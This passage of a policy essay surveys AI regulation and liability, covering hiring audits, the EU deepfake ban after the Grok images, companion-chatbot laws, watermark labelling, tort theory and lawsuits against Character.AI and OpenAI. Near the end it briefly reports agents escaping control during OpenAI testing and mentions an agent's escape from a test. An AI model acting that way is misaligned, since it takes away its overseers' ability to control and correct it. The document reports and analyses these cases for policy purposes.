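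Nobody has published a good estimate of what Colorado's rules will cost. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the state had provided no figures, and asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first duties. The Attorney General offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Companies that operate in several states face more work, because California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, notes that California's rules have very different thresholds and cover only businesses subject to that state's privacy law.

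### What happened in New York City

The oldest evidence on such laws comes from New York City, which began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated hiring tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 30 percent of men and 24 percent of women, the ratio is 0.8, which American officials have long used as a rough warning level. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age, so a tool that discriminates by age could pass.

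For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it, and each employer decides whether its tool does so. Outsiders cannot tell whether an employer that publishes nothing has no such tool, has decided that its recruiters still make the decisions, or is ignoring the law.

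Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a bad result also had a strong reason to decide that the law did not apply to it. The city did little to check. In December 2025 auditors for the New York State Comptroller re-examined 32 companies that the city had reviewed and found at least 17 possible problems, where the city had found one.

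Narrow definitions spare businesses pointless paperwork, but New York's experience suggests they can also make a law almost impossible to enforce if each business applies the definition privately. The EU's approach is better because a company that claims an exemption for a listed use must register the tool and keep a record of its reasoning for inspectors. Colorado sets a lower bar, covering any tool that is more than a trivial factor in a decision, which also leaves employers less room to exclude themselves. From 2028, Colorado's Attorney General must report each January on the number of cases and warnings, which should provide the first official figures on compliance there.

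### Permission in stages

Officials who classify a use must decide how dangerous it is before they have seen much of it. They can instead allow the use on a small scale, watch what happens and loosen the conditions if it goes well. An article in Fortune (2026) argues for this kind of continuous evaluation because nobody who certifies an AI agent can foresee every tool it will later use. It compares this to how governments regulate driving and medical practice.

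A regulatory sandbox applies this idea to new products by letting a company test its product for a limited time under official supervision, sometimes with relief from particular rules. Texas's HB 149 created a sandbox that can last up to 36 months. The AI Omnibus lets the EU's AI Office run its own sandbox, with priority for smaller companies. It also extends real-world testing to AI in products such as medical devices.

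Permission in stages could also work in medicine. Suppose a state let an AI system prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. A physician might approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review each decision after it was made for the next 400, and then check only a weekly sample. Supervision would cost less as evidence built up, and the company would know in advance what it had to do to be supervised less.

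Those numbers would be better for catching common mistakes than rare ones. If the system made a serious error once in every 100 patients, the first 500 would almost certainly reveal it. If it made one in every 1,000, there would be about a 61 percent chance of no such error in the first 500. Five hundred patients would be far too few for a drug that occasionally kills people. The state could limit the possible damage by starting with a mild condition such as acne and allowing only a short list of treatments.

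## Rules against specific harms to consumers and children

Because hiring and lending are useful, the laws on them try to make AI's part in the decisions fairer. Other laws forbid a specific harm or require a safeguard against it, whichever model a product uses. They mostly bind the company that offers the product. Recent examples cover sexual images made without consent, chatbots that act as friends to teenagers, and AI content that people may mistake for real.

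### Grok and the law that already existed

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into his social network X. On December 31, 2025, Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Users then asked Grok to undress photographs of real women and children, and X did not restrict the feature until January 8. In nine days Grok produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, according to estimates in The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*. Eunews reported that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the total at 3 million, plus 20,000 images of children. The group's count includes people in swimwear or underwear as well as nudes.

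On January 14 X promised to stop Grok from depicting people in revealing clothing, but only in places where such images are illegal, according to Storyboard18's *EU opens probe into Elon Musk’s X over Grok sexual deepfake images*. Wired found that in June dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician were still on Grok's website, and that guides to evading the limits circulated openly, as reported in Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

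The EU's Digital Services Act already required the largest online platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, and to report on a new feature before launch if it could greatly change those risks. In late January the Commission began investigating whether X had done so for Grok, according to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026). The case was still undecided in early December. Vergnolle found in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) that X's three yearly risk reports never mentioned Grok, and that X had rated the spread of child abuse images a "low risk item".

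Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more rules or should enforce the ones it has. The Commission first thought existing law was enough, according to Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes*. That view is persuasive for Grok. But the Digital Services Act covers platforms and search engines, so it does not reach a separate app or website whose only function is to digitally undress people, as Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* points out.

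### The European ban

The EU closed that gap with a ban that took effect on December 2, 2026. The ban is in the same amending regulation that postponed the rules on hiring tools. It covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexual activity, without their explicit consent. A separate clause covers child sexual abuse material.

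A company may not offer a system in the EU if the system's purpose is to make such material. It also may not offer a general image tool that lacks reasonable safeguards if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without significant technical changes. Safeguards could include training the model to refuse, filtering requests and generated images, and detecting abuse. When users get around them, the company has to respond.

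The business that sells the image app in the running example must therefore try to block a request for a sexual picture of a colleague. Imperfect safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably make it unlikely enough that the app will produce such a picture.

The definition leaves out partly nude pictures that do not expose intimate parts. One of the best-known Grok images, which showed Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini, helped to provoke the ban but would probably be lawful under it. A narrow definition protects cartoons and apps that let people try on clothes, but it does not help a woman humiliated by a fake picture of herself in underwear.

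The Act may also not cover the person who makes the picture. Its duties on users do not apply to people engaged in "a purely personal non-professional activity", according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Someone at home who uses AI to make a nude image from a colleague's photograph would then be subject only to other laws, such as national criminal law.

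Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). For the imaginary company with $2 billion in revenue, 7 percent is $140 million. Victims can complain to the authorities or go directly to court. An inspector can check a tool in minutes by giving it a test photograph.

Grüne (2026), a statement by Green members of the European Parliament, reports that the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation and the publication Indicator tested the ten most visited "nudify" sites in the EU with an AI-generated photograph. No site refused the photograph, and five supplied a nude picture free of charge. Nine of the ten sites were still online on the first day of the ban.

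The ten sites had 6.3 million visits from the EU in October 2026 and over 38 million worldwide. A year earlier, Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) counted just over 10 million visits to ten leading sites. The two lists may include different sites, so we can't calculate a growth rate from these figures, but they show no sign that use was falling before the ban. It is not yet known whether use has fallen since.

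When enforcement began, Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not named a regulator, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. The site owners may be outside Europe and may ignore a fine. Their suppliers are easier to reach. Eight of the ten sites accept a Google login, all ten use the network company Cloudflare, and at least five take payment through services such as Visa or PayPal. On December 2 the Commission used the Digital Services Act to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they do to keep such apps off their services.

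EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) criticizes legislators for rushing the ban and for still letting European companies export systems they may not sell at home. Philipp Hacker, a law professor, said in Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) that the ban should at least make large companies think harder about safeguards. That is the most likely early benefit, because large companies have European revenue to lose.

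### The American removal rule

The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, regulates the publication of intimate images, not the AI tools used to make them. The act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish a real or AI-made intimate image of an identifiable person without their consent. If the person is an adult, publication is a crime only if the publisher intends or causes harm and the image is not a matter of public concern.

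Since May 19, 2026, platforms that host users' content have also had to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to remove known copies within 48 hours of a valid request. The victim must sign the request, identify the image and state in good faith that it is non-consensual, according to National Law Review's *FTC Begins Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026). A violation can cost the platform $53,088. Email and broadband providers are exempt, according to Mondaq's *May 19 Deadline For TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance* (2026).

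Enforcement depends heavily on victims. In *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, tells victims to contact it if a platform doesn't act within 48 hours. But a victim must first find the image, and she may never learn of one that circulates in a private group.

The agency wrote to 15 large companies before the deadline, and Newsroom America reported warnings to a dozen more websites the day after. In September a court imposed the first sentence under the Act, 15 years in prison. *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that the man's crimes also included threats of violence against numerous victims, so the sentence is a poor guide to the likely punishment for publishing a fake image alone.

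The 48-hour limit also puts lawful speech at risk. A platform may have to pay if it wrongly leaves an image up, but the Act protects it if it removes an image in good faith. A cautious platform will therefore remove some lawful images.

For a fake sexual picture of an adult colleague, the two systems compare roughly as follows.

| Step | European Union | US federal law |
|---|---|---|
| A business sells an app that makes such pictures | Banned since December 2, 2026 | The Take It Down Act does not apply |
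| A large app store offers the app | Must assess and reduce the risk | The Take It Down Act does not apply |
| Someone makes the picture at home and shows nobody | Probably outside the AI Act; national law varies | The Take It Down Act does not apply |
| That person posts it | National criminal law | A crime, if the Act's conditions apply |
| A platform leaves it up after a complaint | Must act on illegal content, with no fixed deadline | Must remove it within 48 hours |

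Sexual deepfakes are common. By April 2026 people had downloaded nudify apps 483 million times, and UNICEF reported sexual deepfakes of 1.2 million children in 2025, according to Legal 500's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026). The number of downloads is a poor measure of the number of victims, since one user may target nobody or a whole school class. No published evidence shows that either law has reduced the number of images.

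### Companion chatbots and self-harm

Far more teenagers use companion chatbots than are harmed by them. In a 2025 survey by the advocacy group Common Sense Media, 72 percent of Americans aged 13 to 17 had tried an AI companion. That October, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The estimate does not measure how many of them ChatGPT helped or hurt.

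California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. It excludes customer service bots and some others. The duties fall on the operator, the company that offers the chatbot to the public. In the running example, the operator is the downstream business that told the model to act as a devoted friend, regardless of who trained it.

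The operator must have and publish a procedure to stop the chatbot from producing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the chatbot must refer them to a crisis line. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect such statements and to provide a similar referral. Connecticut followed in 2026 with SB 5, which also covers users who show signs of self-harm.

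Neither the California nor the New York law requires operators to alert a parent or call an ambulance, and the number of false alarms may be one reason. Suppose an app has a million users and 1,500 of them are at risk, the same share as in OpenAI's estimate. A detector that catches 90 percent of those people and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else would flag 1,350 users who are at risk and nearly 10,000 who are not. Showing a helpline number to users flagged by mistake does little harm, but sending police to their homes would do a great deal.

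Both laws also require operators to remind users regularly that the companion is not human. New York requires this for every user, at the start and every three hours. California requires it every three hours, only for users the operator knows to be minors, and the reminder must also suggest taking a break. For those users, California also requires reasonable measures against sexually explicit images.

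The teenager in the running example would benefit only a little. If she talks to the companion for four hours a night, she sees one suggestion to take a break. If she withdraws from her friends but never mentions self-harm, nothing triggers a referral. And if she gave a false age when she signed up, the operator may not know that California's duties towards minors apply.

Anyone can check for the most obvious breach, a missing helpline number, by typing a worrying message. A failure that develops over months of conversation is harder to find, and may be discovered only when a family reads the messages afterwards. California lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation. In New York, only the Attorney General can enforce the rules, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

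No published evidence shows that these laws have reduced self-harm. From July 2027, California will require operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, but a rising number could reflect either better detection or more distress. Companies have also changed their products for other reasons. Character.AI, a leading companion app, ended open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025, after bereaved families sued it and shortly before SB 243 took effect.

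### Labels on AI content

The third harm is deception, for example a faked recording of a politician that voters believe. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that offer generators of text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. Generators already on the market had four extra months to comply, so the requirement took effect for many popular tools only days ago.

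A business that publishes a deepfake must also visibly disclose that the content is artificial. Satire and art need only a disclosure that does not spoil the work. AI-written text on matters of public interest needs a label unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The exemption for personal activity applies here too, so a private individual who makes a deepfake as a joke may not have to label it.

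Some machine-readable marks survive editing better than others. The simplest is a signed record attached to the file, stating which tool made it. A screenshot does not carry over the record, and many platforms strip such data when users upload a picture. An invisible watermark is sturdier because it spreads a faint pattern across the pixels. It can survive some cropping and compression, but it can also be removed deliberately. In *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, Zhao and colleagues (2024) added random noise to watermarked pictures and had an image model reconstruct them. The results looked much like the originals, but detectors often failed to find the mark.

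Text is even harder to mark. A generator can mark it by choosing certain words slightly more often, but a short message has too few words to detect the pattern reliably, and paraphrasing weakens it. People who run an open-weight image model at home can often turn off its marking.

The Act requires marks to be robust only "as far as this is technically feasible". Given these limits, marks will mostly identify content from people who are not trying to hide its origin. This helps a newsroom sort thousands of pictures, as long as its editors do not assume that unmarked pictures are genuine.

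An inspector can easily test whether a generator marks its output, but an unlabelled deepfake that fools everyone goes undetected. So there is no reliable count of undisclosed AI content, and no evidence so far that the European labelling duties have reduced deception. Labels would also do little for a person shown in a sexual deepfake, who suffers even if everyone knows it is fake.

### Strengths and costs of naming a harm

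Such rules can take effect quickly by legislative standards. The European ban took effect 11 months after the Grok images appeared, while the high-risk rules in the same package will apply more than three years after the AI Act entered into force. Few businesses bear the cost of complying. The 40-person hiring firm, for example, has no duties under the ban or SB 243. But small models are not exempt, so the newcomer with no revenue would have the same basic duty to build safeguards into an image tool as the company with $2 billion.

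The response was slower for victims than it might seem, because sexual deepfakes became popular in 2017, according to Entrevue, and legislators acted against the tools only after a scandal on a major platform. A rule drafted around one scandal can also fail to cover later forms of the harm, or even part of the original harm, as with the bikini pictures.

Protecting children is also difficult because an operator cannot identify minors without learning something about every user's age. It can ask for identity documents or a face scan, but this excludes some adults and creates records that could be stolen. It can instead estimate age from how people write, but some adults will be mistaken for minors and have to prove their age. California's law avoids requiring checks on everyone by covering only users the operator knows are minors, but this gives operators a reason not to find out. New York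 avoids the need for age checks by requiring reminders for users of all ages, which is workable only because reminders inconvenience adults so little. A ban on companion chatbots for minors would need much more reliable checks.

Of the four harms in the running example, these rules directly address the sexual picture and, in part, the teenager's companion. They do not protect the older job applicant, who is covered by hiring and discrimination law. Another prohibition would not help the hospital either, because the break-in is already a crime and no single request involves a forbidden output that the developer could block.

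## Liability for harm after it happens

The family of the teenager who came to harm while using a companion chatbot may be able to sue even if no company broke a chatbot law. Liability can apply to harms that legislatures did not foresee, and the prospect of paying damages gives companies a reason to take care beforehand. But the family has to find someone to sue, prove its case and wait, often for years.

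### Three grounds for a claim

To prove negligence, the family must show that a company owed the teenager a duty of care, failed to act as a reasonable company would, and so caused her injury.

Product liability concerns the product's condition. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) distinguishes manufacturing defects, where a copy differs from the intended design; design defects, which affect every copy; and missing or ineffective warnings.

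Strict liability makes a company pay for harm it caused even if it was careful. American courts apply it to manufacturing defects and to "abnormally dangerous" activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger as examples of such activities. Many states also describe liability for defective designs as strict, but their courts often ask whether a safer design was reasonably available, which brings these claims close to negligence.

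| Ground | The business that sells the companion | The developer of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Liable if reasonable care called for something it left out, such as crisis referrals, and the omission caused the harm | Liable if it should have foreseen that its model would encourage self-harm in this role, and did too little about it |
| Product liability | Liable for a harmful defect in the finished app | Liable if the model itself was defective, or if the developer took a substantial part in building it into the app and this made the app defective |
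| Strict liability for dangerous activities | Probably not liable, since such apps are common and most users come to no harm | Probably not liable for the companion, though Weil would apply this rule to frontier AI development |

### When a company owes a precaution

The American judge Learned Hand gave negligence an economic test in 1947. In its modern form, a company owes a precaution if the cost, B, is less than the fall in the probability of harm, p, multiplied by the loss, L:

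B < (fall in p) × L

Suppose a developer could spend $30 million a year on better defences against the theft and misuse of its model, and these would cut the yearly chance of a $20 billion loss from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The expected saving is 0.005 × $20 billion, or $100 million a year. This is more than the defences cost, so the developer has a duty to adopt them.

Juries seldom do this calculation, and nobody knows the real probabilities for a frontier model. But the test explains why liability works better for some harms than for others. If a $100,000 filter would prevent one $2 million injury a year, a company that expects to pay for the injury will buy the filter.

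If the developer has only $4 billion in assets, it cannot cover the full $20 billion loss, so the precaution saves it only 0.005 × $4 billion, or $20 million a year. Skipping the precaution leaves the company $10 million a year better off but society as a whole $70 million a year worse off. The company would need more than $6 billion in assets before the precaution saved it more than it cost.

A company may still take the precaution out of conscience or concern for its reputation. But its legal incentive to do so is weakest for the largest disasters. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate.

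### Insurance and punitive damages

A legislature could require the developer to insure against the whole $20 billion. Before the insurer's costs and profit, a fair premium would be $200 million a year without the precaution and $100 million with it. The developer would then spend $30 million on the precaution to save $100 million in premiums.

This works only if the insurer can check the precaution and estimate how much it helps, which is hard without a record of past losses. Few insurers could pay out $20 billion on one policy. If none offered cover, the requirement would work like a licensing system in which private insurers refused every licence. The newcomer, which spends $80 million a year in total, could not afford even the lower premium.

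By February 2026, according to Harvard College (2026), Weil was proposing strict liability, insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous abilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risks. American courts usually reserve punitive damages, which are paid on top of compensation, for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil would use them to charge a company for making a catastrophe more likely, even though the catastrophe did not happen.

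Suppose a release carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected loss of $100 million. It also carries a 1 in 10 chance of a smaller accident that does $10 million of damage. To make the developer bear the expected loss from the catastrophe, a court would have to award $1 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident, which a company with $4 billion could pay.

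However, the award would be 100 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court has indicated that the Constitution rarely allows a ratio above single digits. A court setting the award would also have to estimate the chance of the catastrophe, and experts would probably disagree about that by a factor of ten or more.

Companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe much less likely. In comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledges this danger. When setting damages, he would give heavy weight to how closely the risk of such an accident is correlated with the risk of catastrophe. An agent's escape from a test might then justify a large award, while a chatbot's bad tax advice would not.

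In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil argues that liability should be the main tool of AI policy. Weil was responding to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see liability mostly as a "gap-filler" until regulators have proper rules. Under current law, the three have the better case on catastrophes, because a company with $4 billion can ignore most of a $20 billion loss it causes. Weil's position depends on changes to insurance and damages rules that lawmakers have not yet made.

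### Garcia and the question of what a chatbot is

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had been having sexualised conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. Her lawyers call the case the first American wrongful death suit against an AI company.

The defendants argued that the app was not a product and that free speech protected its output. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the main claims proceed. According to *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?*, by the law firm Winston & Strawn, the judge treated the app as a product where the alleged defect lay in its design rather than in the ideas it expressed. The judge also declined to rule at that stage that the chatbot's replies were protected speech.

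Google said it had neither made nor distributed the app. The judge held that Google could still be liable as the maker of a component, because Garcia alleged that it had supplied technology and computing power and played a substantial part in building its models into the app. The same argument could apply to a developer that works closely with a downstream business, but it would be weaker against a developer that only sells access to a model on standard terms.

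The ruling is a limited precedent, because at that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true. Defence lawyers writing in Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* consider the product question still open. No jury will decide it in this case, because Character.AI and Google agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families. The filings did not disclose terms or include an admission of liability, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*. The judge then dismissed Garcia's suit, according to Mealey's *Family Settles AI Chatbot Negligence Suit Against Character Technologies* (2026).

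### Raine and the other ChatGPT cases

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They claim wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They also say OpenAI could have blocked conversations about self-harm, as it already blocked requests for copyrighted material. Proving this would help show that a safer design was available.

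OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that ChatGPT had told Adam more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts years before he used it. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that OpenAI also blamed his "misuse" of the product.

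In February 2026 a judge combined Raine with 11 other California cases, over the Raines' opposition, and paused them until a trial judge took over. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists the twelve cases. Lawyers for seven plaintiffs blame features such as ChatGPT's flattery, its human-like manner and its memory for intimate details. In August, a year after the Raines sued, the new judge approved the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

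The plaintiffs focus on design partly because of Section 230, a federal law that generally protects online services from lawsuits over content that other people supply. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) describes this defence as unlikely to succeed, but notes that OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service". If a court agrees that it is a service, product liability will not apply, although the families could still claim negligence.

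Social media cases offer some guidance on how courts may treat harm from AI. In June 2026 a California judge upheld a jury's award of millions of dollars against Meta and YouTube for harm to a minor, finding substantial evidence that Instagram's design, regardless of its content, had harmed her. Meta expects to overturn the decision on appeal, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* (2026). In New York, however, a federal judge dismissed an addiction suit against the betting company DraftKings because the state's product liability law requires physical injury. A teenager who became isolated but was not physically hurt might therefore lose in New York.

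Other cases concern people who never used the chatbot. Victims of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University and their families say that ChatGPT helped the accused gunman. OpenAI replied that it is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and on November 25 OpenAI again asked the court to dismiss them (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

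The hospital in the running example would face the same defence, since a criminal's decision came between the developer and the harm. Courts sometimes hold a company responsible anyway if it could have foreseen the crime and reasonable care would have prevented it.

### Suits by ten states

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI over ChatGPT's safety, and its complaint also names Sam Altman personally. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the ten counts include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and that the state wants up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI ignored repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company.

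Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on October 14 with separate lawsuits that share lawyers and much of their text. With Florida's case, nine state courts will therefore consider many of the same claims. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of deceiving parents and other users by telling them its products were safe. The states also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them.

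The hardest question in Raine is whether ChatGPT caused a particular death. A state suing for deception can avoid that question, because it generally has to show only that OpenAI's statements were misleading. But as with California's safety plans, a company could comply with the law by promising less.

California sued OpenAI on November 16 over its testing and the July intrusion at Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack "the predictable result" of a culture that puts growth before safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI,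 Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

The state's first claim, under its Unfair Competition Law, covers misleading statements and unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Its second is public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms or endangers a considerable number of people. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) puts the requested penalty at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two named companies would owe $400,000 together. The total would be far larger if the court counted a violation for every customer who read a misleading statement.

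California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to change its practices. A court order on testing could matter more than the money, because a judge would in effect set safety rules for OpenAI alone. No court has ruled on the claims.

### What changes in Europe on December 9

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market from December 9, 2026. The old directive, from 1985, left it unclear whether software was a product. The new one expressly includes software, and therefore AI systems, whether customers install them or use them over the internet.

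Liability is strict, so the teenager's family would have to prove that the companion was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and some losses of property and data. It also removes countries' old option to cap a manufacturer's total liability.

The family could claim against the app's maker, and against the model's developer if a defect in the model made the app defective. If the developer is outside the EU, its importer or authorised representative can be liable too. Free and open-source software is exempt when its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity, but a business that builds a defective product on it can still be liable.

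Courts will be able to order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the family has a plausible case. If the company refuses, the court must presume the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the family shows that its claim is probably right. The company can try to rebut these presumptions. In most countries it can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

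The directive offers little help to the other victims in the running examples. Discrimination alone does not count as damage, so the older job applicant must rely on employment law. The woman in the fake sexual picture can claim only if she suffers a medically recognised injury. The hospital cannot claim for equipment or data it uses only for its work, although a patient injured because of a defective product could claim.

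In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped some victims with claims that depend on fault under national law, including claims for discrimination. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had led to the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal spared companies another set of rules but left victims with different rules of proof in each country.

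### Proof, cost and lost benefits

Causation is especially hard to prove for self-harm, which usually has several causes. Suppose 3 in 10,000 heavy users of an app harm themselves, and 2 in 10,000 would have done so without it. The app caused a third of the cases, so the chance that it caused any one family's loss is one in three. Civil courts normally require a chance of more than one in two, so the company might pay nothing. If only 1 in 10,000 would have harmed themselves anyway, the chance rises to two in three, and the company might have to pay every family, including those whose loss the app did not cause.

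Conversation logs can improve on such averages by showing what the chatbot wrote to one person and how that person replied. The European disclosure rules should help families get these logs. The presumptions help families further, but also make it more likely that a company pays for a death it did not cause.

Critics also object that outcomes are unpredictable. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his delusions, and their deaths led to one suit in state court and another in federal court. In April a judge let both continue, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) points out that even a company that wins may first have to hand over years of internal tests and design records. Appeal rulings should make the law clearer over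 time, but settlements like the one in Garcia delay those rulings.

These costs threaten small firms most. One serious case could bankrupt the companion business before trial. Insurance can spread the cost, though some insurers have begun to exclude AI from general business policies. Exempting small firms would shift the loss to the teenager's family, who are even less able to bear it, and would leave the firms with little financial reason to be careful.

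Another objection is that liability counts a product's harms but not its benefits. Leicht, in *AI Is Not A Product*, observes that a company cannot escape a claim by showing how many other people its system has helped. The same general knowledge that makes a model a good tutor may also help a criminal, so a company held liable for the crimes may stop offering the model as a tutor. Leicht also cites Dean Ball's argument that strict liability could paralyse the use of AI agents, because nobody can predict in detail what they will do.

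This objection is weaker against negligence. The burden B includes whatever users lose from a precaution. If the only way to prevent a rare injury were to make the tutor useless, B would be very large and the company would not be required to do it. Many American design claims involve a similar comparison. But a jury that has just heard from a bereaved family may give too little weight to millions of satisfied users who are not in court.

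Under strict liability, a company is liable even if its precautions were reasonable, so Leicht's point is stronger there. Weil's side can reply that the company earns money from the benefits and so should pay for the harms. This reply is only partly right, because companies rarely capture the full value of what they sell. A student, for example, may gain far more from an AI tutor than the subscription costs.

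### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from some or all liability if it meets a stated standard. An early version of California's SB 813 would have given developers a defence in injury suits if an approved private body had certified their models. The RISE Act, a 2025 bill by Senator Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers when professionals such as doctors make mistakes using their models, if the developers publish details of those models. The professionals would remain responsible to their clients.

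These protections suit companies that want to know their duties in advance. The companion business could pay for a fixed list of tests and crisis features and stop worrying that one jury verdict might bankrupt it. A developer might also agree to outside inspection that it would otherwise resist.

This protection also weakens developers' incentive to do better than the standard. Suppose the standard requires $10 million of testing but not the $30 million precaution described above. With full protection, a developer that has paid for the tests cannot reduce its liability further by taking the precaution, even though doing so would prevent $100 million in expected losses. Injured people may also go without compensation, and fewer lawsuits mean that fewer internal documents become public. These losses grow as the standard becomes outdated, which happens quickly in AI.

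Legislators can offer partial protection. They could let compliance count as evidence of reasonable care, which an injured person could rebut by showing that the company knew of a danger the standard did not cover. They could also protect a compliant company from punitive damages but still require it to pay ordinary compensation. The teenager's family could still recover its losses, but Weil's method of charging companies for catastrophic risk would no longer apply to any company that met the standard.

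## Dividing duties between developers and the companies that build on their models

When a companion chatbot harms a teenager, a court can divide the blame between the business that sold the chatbot and the developer that trained the model, but a legislature has to assign safety duties before anyone is harmed. It can assign them to the developer, the downstream business or both, and each company will adjust its own effort to what the law requires of the other.

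One natural principle is that each company should answer for what it controls. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats an AI product as a stack of layers and would hold whoever controls a layer responsible for its failures. A downstream business would not be responsible for layers it cannot control, even if it were named the owner of the whole system. This works well when a failure starts in one layer, but sometimes both companies can guard against the same failure. For example, a developer can train its model to respond carefully to suicidal remarks, and a business that runs a companion chatbot on that model can add a filter that catches them. Each precaution makes the other less necessary, so each company has a reason to leave the job to the other.

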